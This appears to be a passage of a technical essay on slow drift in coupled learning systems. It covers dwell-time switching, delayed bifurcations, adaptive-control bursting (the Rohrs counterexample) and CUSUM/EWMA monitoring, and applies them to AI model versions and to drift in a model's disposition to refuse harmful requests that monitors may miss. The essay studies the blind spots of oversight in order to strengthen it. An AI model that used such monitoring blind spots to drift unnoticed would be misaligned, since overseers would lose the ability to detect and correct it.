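The reason, as *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes it, is that a switch can add energy, which the system needs time to dissipate. A strict minimum wait guarantees that time, but Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed in 1999 that an average is enough. They allow the number of switches between times s and t to be at most

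N₀ + (t − s)/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts. Suppose each configuration has an energy that decays at a rate of at least 2r, and that switching raises the energy by at most a factor μ. Over a long period the decay wins if

τ > ln μ / (2r)

With μ = 10 and r = 0.1 per day, switches may come every 12 days on average. Bursts don't threaten stability in the long run, but a burst of three switches can multiply the energy by 1,000, which makes the errors about 32 times larger before they start to fall.

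The energies matter here because a wait that is long enough as a strict minimum can be too short as an average, as a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) shows. Someone who finds by trial that a system tolerates a change every 12 days therefore can't conclude that it tolerates two changes in one week and none for the next two and a half weeks.

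A mandatory wait can also do harm, because it keeps a bad configuration in place. Hespanha and Morse point out that some nonlinear systems can diverge to infinity before the wait is over. Their alternative is hysteresis, which means switching only when the current controller's error score exceeds the best candidate's by a set margin. They prove that a large enough margin keeps switching slow on average, even with bounded noise and disturbances. The proof assumes that one of a finite list of candidates fits the process, but a developer whose next model version doesn't exist yet has no such list.

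### Testing versions one at a time

Both versions in the example above would pass a test that ran each one long enough to see whether it settled, even from a bad starting state. The growth occurs only when the versions run in sequence. To catch it, a tester would have to start each version from the state its predecessor left and switch versions at the same pace as in real use.

How much this matters for AI depends on how much carries over from one version to the next. A chat model that starts every conversation with an empty context inherits little from its predecessor. An agent with a lasting memory inherits whatever earlier versions stored in it, and a model trained on its predecessor's output inherits some of its errors.

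If one fixed measure of error shrinks at every step under every version, no sequence of versions can make it grow. In the example, ordinary length doesn't meet this condition, because version A's first step increases an error's length from 1 to 2.06. If each version has its own measure, as with the energies above, the factor μ applies again, and so does the need to wait between version changes.

### Loss of stability that shows up late

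So far, slower change has always helped. It doesn't help when the slow variable carries the system across a threshold where the fast loop stops being stable. Consider

dx/dt = yx

dy/dt = ε

starting from y = −1. While y is negative, x = 0 is stable and deviations shrink. Once y is positive, they grow. One might expect trouble at y = 0, but the exact solution is

x = x₀ · exp[(y² − 1)/(2ε)]

With ε = 0.01, x has shrunk by a factor of about 10²² when y reaches zero. It then starts to grow, but regains its starting size only at y = +1, whatever ε is. At y = 0.9 it is still below a ten-thousandth of its starting size, and at y = 1.1 it is 36,000 times larger than at the start. Making the drift ten times slower therefore makes the quiet period past the threshold ten times longer.

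A monitor on x would show x shrinking as the system approached the threshold and staying small long afterwards. A test with y frozen could find the problem, but only if the tester disturbed the system. With y held at 0.2 and x pushed to 0.01, the deviation grows about 55-fold within 20 units of time. This is the reverse of the Markus-Yamabe case, where the frozen snapshots looked stable but the path was unstable.

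Tzou, Ward and Kolokolnikov (2018), in *Slowly varying control parameters, delayed bifurcations, and the stability of spikes*, use the same equation to introduce delays in chemical reaction models. In one simulation, they slowly raised a parameter past 2.114, the threshold beyond which the height of a concentration spike should oscillate. The oscillations reached full size only at about 2.75, compared with a predicted 2.83. In another model, the spike's own slow drift, rather than an outside change to a parameter, carried it across the threshold. With enough delay, the spike could pass completely through the unstable zone before the oscillations took hold. Similarly, adaptive controllers can burst after their parameters drift quietly into instability.

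### How long the delay can last

To find the exit point in general, let r(y) be the growth rate of small deviations, negative before the threshold and positive after it. For a slow variable that moves at constant speed, the entry and exit points satisfy

∫ r(y) dy = 0, from y_in to y_out

The system leaves when the growth after the threshold has cancelled the decay before it. If deviations grow four times as steeply past zero as they decayed before it, a system that enters at −1 leaves at 0.5.

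According to this formula, the longer a system spends in the stable region, the longer the delay, without limit. This holds in the example because x = 0 remains an exact resting point for every y. In most systems the resting point moves as y changes, and the fast variable trails slightly behind it. This small gap keeps disturbing the system and can shorten the delay.

Neishtadt (2026), in *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations*, works out the limit on the delay for a Hopf bifurcation, where stability gives way to growing oscillations. The result requires the equations to be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series reproduces them exactly near each point, and a delay is then unavoidable. Equations that are only smooth, meaning that they have derivatives of every order, don't guarantee a delay, and Neishtadt cites examples where it shrinks to zero as ε does.

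The delay in an analytic system usually has a maximum. Every path that settled before a certain entry threshold leaves at almost the same place, called the buffer point. To locate it, Neishtadt treats slow time as a complex number and looks for a value at which one eigenvalue of the oscillating pair is zero. The real part of the accumulated growth stays constant along two curves that run from that value to the real axis, meeting it at the entry threshold and the buffer point. The prediction is accurate to within a constant times ε|ln ε| in slow time.

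Suppose deviations oscillate at frequency 0.5 and grow at rate y. The eigenvalue y − 0.5i vanishes at y = 0.5i, and the curves from that point meet the real axis at −0.5 and 0.5. A system that settled at y = −0.3 leaves the resting point near y = 0.3, but one that settled at −1 or −10 leaves near 0.5. An early example by Shishkova had this simple form. Neishtadt's new theorem handles the more typical case, where the resting point splits into two branches at the complex value of y where the eigenvalue vanishes.

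At another kind of threshold, a transcritical bifurcation, two resting points meet and exchange stability. Pérez-Cervera and Teruel show in a simplified model that the delay there normally vanishes as ε shrinks. It persists only if one parameter is almost exactly 1. For a delay of 0.5 with ε = 0.02, the parameter must equal 1 to within about one part in 70 billion. The long delay in the worked example therefore depends on x = 0 staying exactly, or almost exactly, at rest.

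### Noise shortens the delay

Noise keeps x from shrinking to 10⁻²² of its starting size. With random disturbances of size σ, growth starts from roughly σ, and the jump comes near

y ≈ √(2ε ln(1/σ))

as long as this is smaller than the delay without noise. Lythe (1994), in *Noise and dynamic transitions*, illustrates the formula with ε = 0.01 and σ = 10⁻¹⁰, starting from y = −0.8. The jump comes at about 0.68 instead of 0.8, so even noise of one part in ten billion has a visible effect. Berglund and Gentz (2000), in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, proved that paths very probably leave between √ε and a constant times √(ε ln(1/σ)).

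Unlike the delay without noise, the delay with noise depends on the speed of drift. With σ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a jump near 0.53 for ε = 0.01 and near 0.053 for ε = 0.0001. When drift is slower, the system goes less far past the threshold before it jumps, but it takes about 530 units of time to get there instead of 53, so the overseer waits longer for the visible sign.

An alarm based on the size of x still comes late. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 10⁻⁶, x typically reaches 0.01 about 39 units of time after the threshold. Under the linear equation, x then takes only about 10 more units of time to reach 1.

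Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, measured such a delay in a laboratory combustor burning methane and air. As the mixture grows richer in fuel, the flame and the sound in the chamber can start to reinforce each other, until the chamber roars at more than 150 decibels. When the group enriched the mixture steadily instead of holding it at each setting, the roar began later, and faster enrichment delayed it more. The system then jumped to a louder state than it would have under a very slow change. When they made the mixture leaner again, the roar did not stop at the setting where it had begun. They warn that in such systems, a fast change can cause irreversible damage even if the operator reverses it on detecting the jump.

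### Warning signs before the threshold

A system close to losing its stability recovers slowly from disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. In the example the recovery time is 1/|y|, so it rises tenfold as y goes from −1 to −0.1. Noise then accumulates for longer before it fades. Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, show that the variance of x is approximately

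σ² / (2|y|)

which also rises tenfold. Successive observations become more alike as well. Someone who watches the variance and the correlation between neighboring observations may therefore see a threshold coming without knowing where it is.

The signal is weaker when the drift is faster. Within about √ε of the threshold, the variance stops following the formula because x doesn't have time to spread out. The variance at y = 0 is about 18 times its value at y = −1 if ε = 0.01, and about 180 times if ε = 0.0001. Faster drift also leaves less time to measure the variance. A system with ε = 0.01 takes ten units of time to move from y = −0.2 to y = −0.1, and the standard error of a variance estimated over that period is about as large as the variance itself. With ε = 0.0001, the move takes 1,000 units and the error is about 12%.

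False alarms can come from the noise. If σ rises by half, the variance rises 2.25-fold, as it would if y had moved from −1 to −0.44. Correlation helps to tell the two apart, because stronger noise alone doesn't change it in this model. But if the disturbances become more persistent, variance and correlation both rise even though the system is as stable as before. A system may also approach a threshold and turn back, in which case the warning was accurate but no jump follows.

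Misses are harder to guard against. The method works only if the measured quantity responds to the failing part of the system. It also assumes that the jump comes from a gradual loss of stability. Bonciolini and colleagues distinguish this from noise-induced tipping, in which a large enough disturbance throws the system from one stable state into another. The original state may remain equally stable until the jump, so recovery need not slow down beforehand.

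### Tipping caused by speed

Bonciolini and colleagues also describe rate-induced tipping, in which the slow variable moves too fast for the fast one to follow and the system leaves its stable state for another. For a simple version, take

dx/dt = 1 − (x − y)²

dy/dt = ε

For any frozen y, x has a stable resting point at y + 1 and an unstable one at y − 1. Small deviations from the stable point decay at a rate of 2 whatever the value of y, so a tester could check every value and find the same healthy recovery.

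If y moves at a speed below 1, x follows it at a distance of √(1 − ε). Above 1, x cannot keep up at any distance and falls behind without limit. The critical speed in this example is comparable to the fast loop's, so a truly slow loop would be safe.

A loop that is slow on average may still move too far in a single step. If y jumps by more than 2 at once, x ends up below the unstable point and runs away, even if nothing else changes for a year. Two jumps of 1.5 with a pause between them do no harm. A slow release schedule can therefore contain a change that is too abrupt for whatever depends on it, such as an agent's stored procedures, and the jump could not be predicted from the variance of x beforehand. "Alignment tipping", a phrase from research on self-evolving agents, describes a collapse in observed behavior and need not involve any of these mechanisms.

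### Which conditions neural networks meet

Neural networks plausibly meet some of the conditions. Developers usually choose small training steps, so the weights change gradually within one run. Adaptation within a conversation is also often vastly faster than adaptation through new releases. Many networks are analytic functions of their weights, including transformers built with smooth activation functions. Networks that use the common ReLU activation are not, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero.

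The other conditions are more doubtful. Applying the limit on ε requires knowing how strongly the loops affect each other, and if the fast loop is a conversation, it may end before it settles. The dwell-time theorems require a known decay rate for every version and a bound on the harm from each switch. Neishtadt's theorem applies to noiseless differential equations, whereas training proceeds in discrete steps on random batches of data. Noise would normally make the short, logarithmic delay the better estimate.

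But there are directions in which training noise vanishes. Consider a minimal network that multiplies its input s by two weights in turn, both equal to x, to predict a target. Let c be the average product of input and target, q the average of s², and w the strength of weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights toward zero. Training by gradient descent in small steps then follows

dx/dt = (c − w)x − qx³

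When x is near zero, this is the delay example with y = c − w. Suppose the training data shift slowly, so that c rises from below w to above it. Training would then favor using the input, but x has shrunk almost to zero and takes a long time to grow back. Random batches make c fluctuate, but the fluctuations multiply x, so they can't push x away from zero. The network could train on the new data for a long time with almost no visible change, then learn to use the input quite suddenly. Optimizers that enlarge small gradients, such as Adam, would shorten this delay.

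It is unknown whether large models have such directions that affect a disposition like refusing harmful requests. Researchers could look for them by slightly disturbing the weights of successive checkpoints and seeing whether further training on the current data removes or enlarges the disturbance.

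## Parameter drift and sudden failure in adaptive controllers

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to the autopilots of the 1950s, which had to work in flight conditions too varied for any fixed settings. By the early 1980s, engineers had found that the settings could drift for a long time while the output stayed steady, and then the controller could suddenly fail. They studied this mostly in simulated systems where they knew all the equations, so the causes are unusually clear.

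### How an adaptive controller works

The plant is whatever the controller steers, such as an aircraft or a motor. Take a plant with output x and control signal u:

dx/dt = −x + 2u

The designer wants x to follow a command r in the way that a reference model would:

dx_m/dt = −3x_m + 3r

The controller sets u = a·x + b·r, where a and b are adjustable gains. With a = −1 and b = 1.5, the plant behaves exactly like the reference model. But the designer doesn't know the numbers in the plant's equation, so the controller has to find the gains itself. It computes the tracking error e = x − x_m and keeps changing the gains:

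da/dt = −γ · e · x

db/dt = −γ · e · r

If x is too high while r is positive, b falls, which lowers u. The adaptation gain γ sets how fast the controller learns. The fast variable is x, and the slow variables are a and b.

An early version, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each gain in the direction that reduced the squared error. It could go unstable if the error responded too late to a change in the gains. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers replaced it with rules like the one above, derived from Lyapunov functions, and could then prove that the tracking error tends to zero. The proofs don't guarantee that a and b reach −1 and 1.5 unless the signals meet a further condition.

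### Persistent excitation

Each gain multiplies a signal. The list of those signals, here (x, r), is the regressor, written φ. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, give the standard definition: φ is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T, k₁ and k₂ such that, at every time t,

k₁ I ≤ ∫ φφᵀ dτ ≤ k₂ I, from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. The first inequality means that in every window of length T, a change of the parameters in any direction affects the output by at least a fixed amount.

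The constant regressor (1, 1) fails this test. It makes the output θ₁ + θ₂, so if the true values are 1 and 2, estimates of 5 and −2 also give the correct output of 3. The integral is T times a matrix of ones, with eigenvalues 2T for the sum of the parameters and 0 for their difference. The error therefore depends only on the sum of the estimates, and their difference can take any value without changing it. If the regressor then changes to (1, −1), the true output is −1 but the estimates give 7, so the error immediately jumps from 0 to 8.

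A signal can vary constantly and still have this defect. Cao and colleagues give the example (sin t, −sin t), which can be used to estimate only the difference between the two parameters.

The controller above has the same problem whenever it tracks a constant command well. Then x equals r, so the regressor is (r, r), a multiple of (1, 1), and the steady output is correct for any gains with a + b = 0.5. The ideal gains, −1 and 1.5, meet this condition, but so do −10 and 10.5.

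With perfect measurements, the gains would stop somewhere on that line. If a small vibration n gets into the measurement of x, it appears both in the error and in the signal that multiplies a, so the rule for a contains the term −γn², which is never positive. The rule for b has no such term. The controller corrects changes in the sum a + b, because they produce an error, but it can't correct changes in the difference a − b. On average, a falls and b rises, each at half of γ times the mean square of n.

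### The Rohrs counterexample

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated this controller on a plant slightly more complicated than the designer assumed. The plant had a main response and a pair of faster ones that died out about 15 times as quickly. Every physical system has some unmodeled dynamics like these, but the stability proofs of the 1970s assumed there were none.

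The extra responses hardly matter at moderate gains, but they limit how negative a can be. In the designer's model, a more negative a only makes the plant respond faster. A standard stability test shows that with the real plant and the gains held fixed, the loop becomes unstable once a falls below about −17.

The group started the parameter a at −0.65 and held the command at 2. They added a disturbance of size 0.5, oscillating at 8 radians per second, to the measured output. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but meanwhile a drifted until the controller became unstable.

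An even simpler run had a command of zero and a constant disturbance d = 3. The error is then the measured output itself, which settles at d/(1 − 2a), so with γ = 1 the rule for a becomes

da/dt = −d²/(1 − 2a)²

The solution reaches the limit of −17 after about 800 seconds. Over that time, the measured error falls from 1.3 to 0.09, so a monitor tracking the error would show steady improvement throughout.

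The same equation shows that the time to failure is inversely proportional to d², so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to produce the same drift. Rohrs and colleagues also reported this relationship and concluded that no disturbance is too small to cause instability if it lasts long enough.

They also found a failure that was easy to see. When the command oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's response exactly opposes its input, the output grew steadily and then suddenly diverged. With a command at 8 radians per second, the controller settled.

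### The dispute

In an earlier version under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs" and were no serious alternative to other control methods. They also thanked two colleagues for finding errors in simulations they had presented earlier. The 1985 version limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published and allows their use with "safety nets", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

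The journal printed it with a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in the field, who accepted the simulations but disputed how much followed from them. He explained the drift as motion along a line of equilibria, like the line a + b = 0.5 above. Every point on the line is an equilibrium under a constant command, but only one is under a sinusoidal command. Citing the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data", he advised monitoring the excitation and adding test signals or switching off adaptation when excitation is poor.

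The two sides soon worked together on *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985). In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) still thought practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, but described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms. The simulations show that the drift can happen in a simple, realistic plant, but not how often it happens in working controllers, many of which already included safeguards of the kind Åström recommended.

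### Averaging and the stability boundary

Averaging let researchers predict which signals cause drift. If γ is small, the gains barely change during one cycle of the signals, so one can replace the product of error and regressor with its average over the cycle. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) uses averaging to prove a sharp stability boundary that Riedle and Kokotovic had found earlier.

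Let H describe how the plant turns a change in its input into a change in the error, and let v be the result of passing the regressor φ through H. The deviation of the gains from their ideal values, θ, then follows approximately

dθ/dt = −γ R θ, where R is the average of φvᵀ

For every γ below some limit, the gains return to their ideal values if all eigenvalues of R have positive real parts, and drift away if any has a negative real part.

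With a single adapting gain and a sinusoidal signal, R is positive if the plant's response lags by less than a quarter of a cycle. In the Rohrs plant, with a fixed at −0.65 and only b adapting, this holds for frequencies below 4.1 radians per second. Above that frequency, adaptation moves b away from its ideal value instead of toward it. When the command mixes frequencies, their effects add, each in proportion to the square of its amplitude. If the command contains a sine wave at 1 radian per second, a second one at 8 radians per second would need about 2.2 times the amplitude to make b drift.

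So persistent excitation isn't enough by itself. A pure sine wave at 8 radians per second excites b sufficiently but still drives it the wrong way. Slowing the adaptation doesn't help either, although it did for most of the coupled loops in the previous section. Below the limit on γ, the signals alone determine the direction of drift, so a smaller γ only postpones the failure. This result is local because it assumes that the regressor doesn't depend on the gains, which is approximately true only near the ideal values.

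### Bursting

Instability need not be the end of the run. In some controllers, a large error corrects the parameters, the system calms down, and the drift begins again. Engineers call these episodes bursts. Brian Anderson linked them to a lack of persistent excitation in a 1985 paper, and Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives perhaps the simplest example. The plant moves in steps:

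x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) + c + u(t)

The controller's model leaves out the constant c. The controller uses θ as its estimate of the coefficient, whose true value is 1.5, and sets u = 1 − θx to bring the output to 1. After each step, it adjusts θ to reduce its prediction error.

The only resting point is x = 1 with θ = 1.5 + c. There, the output is exactly right, but the estimate θ is wrong because it compensates for the missing constant. With θ held fixed, each step multiplies any deviation of x by −(θ − 1.5). At Åström's settings, the resting point is stable if c = 0.9, but if c = 1.1, deviations near it grow by about 15% per step.

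If θ starts at 1.5, the output settles near 2.1, well above the target, and θ begins to climb. At θ = 2 the output is about 1.4, and at 2.5 it is about 1.05. But the frozen loop is unstable above 2.5, so tracking looks best just before the burst. Once θ passes 2.5, small deviations grow into wide swings. A constant can't account for swings, so the prediction errors now reveal the true coefficient, and the update quickly brings θ back down. The swings die down, and θ starts to climb again.

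Noise can also produce bursts, because an adaptive controller feeds sensor noise into its own parameters. Åström models this as a variable that returns to zero at a randomly fluctuating rate. The variable usually stays close to zero but occasionally makes very large excursions. If the rate fluctuates strongly enough, the variable has infinite variance even though nearly every observation looks ordinary, so a short record without bursts is a poor basis for an alarm limit.

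### A lower bound on the worst case

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that no update rule in a large class can prevent bursts. The class includes any rule that learns the true parameters from rich, undisturbed data, adjusts its estimates at finite speed, and keeps them within a known set of possible values.

The proof uses a disturbance that makes the data look as if they came from a different plant. Suppose the output is θw, where w is the input. The true θ is 1, but the designer knows only that it lies between −4 and 4. If w varies with an amplitude of 0.01, a disturbance of at most 0.05 can make the data match θ = −4 exactly, so a correctly working algorithm converges to −4. If w then jumps to 1, the prediction is off by about 5. With an input of 0.001 and a disturbance of 0.005, the estimate takes longer to converge, but the jump produces the same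 error.

In general, the worst recurring error is at least the largest input multiplied by the greatest distance between the true parameters and any others in the permitted set. This error doesn't shrink to zero as the disturbance does. The bound is for the worst case, in which the input and disturbance are chosen to do harm, and it doesn't give the probability of this happening by chance.

Tsakalis proved a similar bound for a slowly changing plant with no disturbance. While the input is zero, the true parameters can move across the whole permitted set without affecting the output. The estimator therefore cannot detect this drift, and the error appears when the input returns.

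### Remedies and their costs

Leakage, or σ-modification, adds a term to the update that pulls the parameter toward zero, such as −σa in the rule for a. It stops gains from growing without limit, but it also erases correct values when the data no longer support them. Suppose a plant follows dx/dt = x + u, with u = −kx, which is stable only if k is above 1. The gain follows dk/dt = x² − σk, with σ = 0.01, starting from k = 3 and x = 0.01. x soon shrinks to almost zero, and k decays, falling below 1 after 110 units of time. Without noise, x returns to its starting size after about 280 units. By then k has fallen to 0.18, and x jumps to about 0.8 before the gain recovers.

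Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that leakage alone can cause bursts. Their 1986 paper, *Bursting Phenomena in Continuous Adaptive with a Forgetting Factor*, had called for a revision of some published results. This matters beyond control engineering because weight decay in neural networks is a form of leakage. Annaswamy and Fradkov draw a parallel between such modified update rules and regularization, which covers techniques that restrain a model's parameters during training.

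A dead zone switches off the update while the error is below a threshold. This keeps the controller from learning from noise if the designer knows how large the disturbance can be. Tsakalis tested it on a plant with a disturbance of at most 0.5, alternating 85 time units of weak commands with 15 of a strong one. Without a dead zone, the estimates drifted to a destabilizing value in each weak phase, and each strong phase began with a burst. A dead zone with a threshold of 0.6 made the bursts much smaller but left errors of up to almost 2 during the strong phases. If the plant itself changes over time, a dead zone no longer guarantees small errors.

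Projection confines the parameters to a set the designer chooses. In the Rohrs plant, keeping a above −10 would prevent the failure, but a designer who doesn't know about the fast responses has no reason to choose that number. Under Tsakalis's bound, a larger set also allows larger bursts. Tsakalis therefore tried shrinking the set during operation by ruling out parameters that the data contradicted. After an initial burst, this controller tracked accurately with only small bursts. When the experiment began with a strong phase instead, there was no large early burst, so the controller ruled out much less of the set. Its later errors were smaller but lasted longer. The method requires a reliable limit on the disturbance at every moment and works only for a plant that doesn't change.

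Another option is to inject test signals that restore excitation, but these perturb the plant, which the controller is usually there to prevent. Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict between probing and caution in 1960 under the name dual control. The signals must also be strong enough to outweigh the disturbance and lie at frequencies where the plant responds promptly. Kokotovic and colleagues suggest filters that weaken the harmful frequencies, but Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the error only moved the destabilizing frequency lower.

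Finally, the controller can stop adapting once it performs well. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested this on a half-meter aluminum beam. One shaker vibrated the beam at 20 Hz while a second, under adaptive control, tried to cancel the motion at the tip. When adaptation ran continuously, the controller first suppressed the vibration, but then its parameters drifted and the vibration grew again. In the other run, the updates paused whenever a running average of the vibration, taken over about ten samples (one cycle), fell below a threshold. The parameters then remained steady and the vibration stayed low.

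The rule adds little overhead and leaves the update unchanged, but it has been tested only in a simulation and on one laboratory setup, and a proof that the parameters stay bounded is left for future work. The rule also uses the visible error to decide when learning is finished. In Åström's example, the error is smallest when θ is close to its most dangerous value, so a badly chosen threshold could freeze the controller there.

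### Unexercised directions in neural networks

The same geometry applies to neural networks. For small changes, a network's outputs depend almost linearly on its weights, so a test that yields 1,000 numbers can respond to at most 1,000 independent directions of change. In a model with a billion weights, that leaves at least 999,999,000 directions in which a small change has almost no effect on the results. Most of these directions may not matter, but if one affects how the model responds to harmful requests, and neither the training data nor the tests include any, nothing would correct a drift in that direction. Plain gradient descent hardly moves the weights in directions that don't affect the model's outputs on its training data, but weight decay does.

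Much of this engineering doesn't apply to language models, because it depends on knowing the form of the plant and having few parameters. With two gains, a designer can calculate which combinations affect the error and draw the region where the loop is stable. For larger linear models, Cao and colleagues give an algorithm that identifies the excited directions from the data. A language model's outputs are not linear in its weights over larger changes, so the directions of weight change that are visible in its outputs shift during training. No one has a list of inputs that would exercise every disposition, or knows how far the weights can safely move.

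Bursts also require feedback. In Åström's example, the controller uses data from the swings in the output to correct its estimate. A model that has become slightly more willing to help with harmful requests produces no such swings, so its drift may never correct itself.

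## What statistical monitors can and cannot see of slow change

People have to take measurements to find drift that neither corrects itself nor makes a model's outputs swing. Factories have long had the same problem, because a worn tool can shift the size of a part by less than the ordinary variation between parts. To detect such shifts, industrial statisticians developed control charts, which compare successive measurements with limits set around a baseline. How well a chart detects slow drift depends more on where the baseline comes from than on the chart's formula.

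### Three control charts

Let Xₙ be the nth measurement, μ₀ the baseline and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The oldest chart, which Walter Shewhart described in a 1931 book, checks each measurement by itself:

alarm if |Xₙ − μ₀| > Lσ

With the usual L = 3, normally distributed noise crosses a limit about once in 370 measurements. The chart ignores all earlier measurements, so evidence of a small shift does not accumulate, even if the shift lasts for months.

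The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps a running average in which older measurements count for less and less:

Zₙ = r · Xₙ + (1 − r) · Zₙ₋₁

alarm if |Zₙ − μ₀| > Lσ · √(r/(2 − r))

The square root appears because averaging reduces the noise. With r = 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.23σ, so the limits can be much tighter.

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence for a shift:

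Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − μ₀ − k)

alarm if Cₙ > h

Here k is the allowance and h the threshold. Subtracting the allowance at every step keeps the sum near zero when there is no shift. Once the mean has risen by more than k, the sum tends to climb. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a quiet period from driving the sum far below zero, which would delay detection of a later shift. This version detects upward shifts, and a second sum can detect downward ones.

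The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) give the standard rule of setting the allowance k to half the shift one wants to detect. This rule follows from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis explains a measurement than another. For normal noise with σ = 1 and a shift in the mean from 0 to δ, the logarithm of that ratio is δ(X − δ/2). A CUSUM with k = δ/2 therefore adds up log-likelihood ratios divided by δ.

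### False alarms against delay

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to notice in a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2, measured in log-likelihood, detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it causes a false alarm at observation 112.

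Raising a CUSUM's threshold h lengthens the interval between false alarms much more than it delays detection. With σ = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the false-alarm interval is about 940 steps, and the chart detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10. Doubling h to 10 doubles the delay to about 20 steps but lengthens the false-alarm interval 150-fold, to about 141,000. A Shewhart chart with a single upper limit at 3σ has a false-alarm interval of about 740 steps and takes 44 to detect the same shift, while a CUSUM with that false-alarm interval takes about 10.

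For a long false-alarm interval γ, the delay of a correctly tuned CUSUM is approximately

ln γ / I

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per measurement after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations, I = δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

### What CUSUM's optimality assumes

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no rule does much better than CUSUM when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal. This means that, among all rules whose false-alarm interval is at least γ, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay, where the worst case covers both the time of the change and the data before it (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022, *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*).

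The theorem assumes that measurements are independent and that their distribution switches abruptly from one known distribution to another. Slow drift violates the second assumption because it has no single moment of change and no fixed distribution afterwards.

Even when a change is abrupt, a wrong guess about its size can greatly delay detection. An allowance of k = 0.5 is right for a jump of 1 in the mean. If the mean jumps by only 0.1, a CUSUM with that allowance and h = 10 takes about 23,600 steps to raise an alarm. A CUSUM with k = 0.05 and the same false-alarm interval takes about 1,100.

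Several methods handle a change of unknown size. One is to run several CUSUMs with different allowances. Another is to estimate the new mean from the data, as Xie, Moustakides and Xie do with a sliding window of recent measurements. They use the window only to estimate the process after the change, and assume that the distribution before it is fixed and known, typically from historical data.

### Published results for steady drift

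Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, pointed out that statisticians had thoroughly documented how charts respond to a sudden step, but that real alarms often come from gradual change. Bissell calculated run lengths (the number of steps to an alarm) for a mean that changes at a constant rate. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, extended the comparison to Shewhart charts with extra rules for suspicious runs, CUSUMs and EWMAs.

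*Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, Sven Knoth's documentation for a statistical software package, lists published figures for checking the program (ARL stands for average run length). The three CUSUMs below all have a false-alarm interval of about 1,730 steps, and drift is measured in standard deviations per step.

| Drift per step | Steps to alarm, k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.75 | Distance moved at alarm, k = 0.5 |
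|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.63 | 3.80 | 3.45 | 3.8 |

A small allowance is better for slow drift and a large one for fast drift. EWMAs show the same pattern in the weight they give the newest measurement. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* includes Gan's 1991 results for three charts, each with a false-alarm interval of 500 steps. At a drift of 0.001 per step, the chart with a weight of 0.676 takes 289 steps to signal, while the one with a weight of 0.047 takes 185. At a drift of 1 per step, the first chart is faster, taking 4.09 steps while the second takes 5.25.

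A slower drift takes longer to set off an alarm, but the last column of the table shows that the mean has moved less by the time the alarm sounds. All these charts measure from a fixed baseline, and a slower drift gives them more measurements at every distance from it, so slowness alone doesn't hide a change from them.

### One drift, followed for 10,000 steps

The rest of this section uses the example of a quantity whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 and whose mean rises by 0.001 per step. From one measurement to the next, noise changes the value about a thousand times more than drift does, but after 10,000 steps the mean has moved by 10 standard deviations.

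Without noise, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline of zero, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 10 would raise an alarm near step 640 if the mean rose from zero by 0.001 per step. The sum would stay at zero until step 500, when the mean reaches the allowance. After m more steps, the sum would be about 0.0005m², which reaches 10 at about m = 141. The mean would then be about 0.64.

Noise makes the alarm go off sooner because random runs of high measurements push the sum over the threshold. For a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8, the noise-free calculation gives 376 steps at this speed of drift, whereas Gan's published average (1992) is 187. An approximation that treats the mean as constant over short stretches reproduces both that average and the 275 in the table. For the chart in the example, it gives an average of about 480 steps. If the drift were ten times slower, the alarm would take about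 3,000 steps, and the mean would have moved by only 0.3 by then.

Without drift, the same chart raises a false alarm about once in 141,000 steps. The fixed baseline therefore detects the change when it is about a twentieth of the size it reaches by step 10,000, with few false alarms.

### Why a fast learner's error stays small

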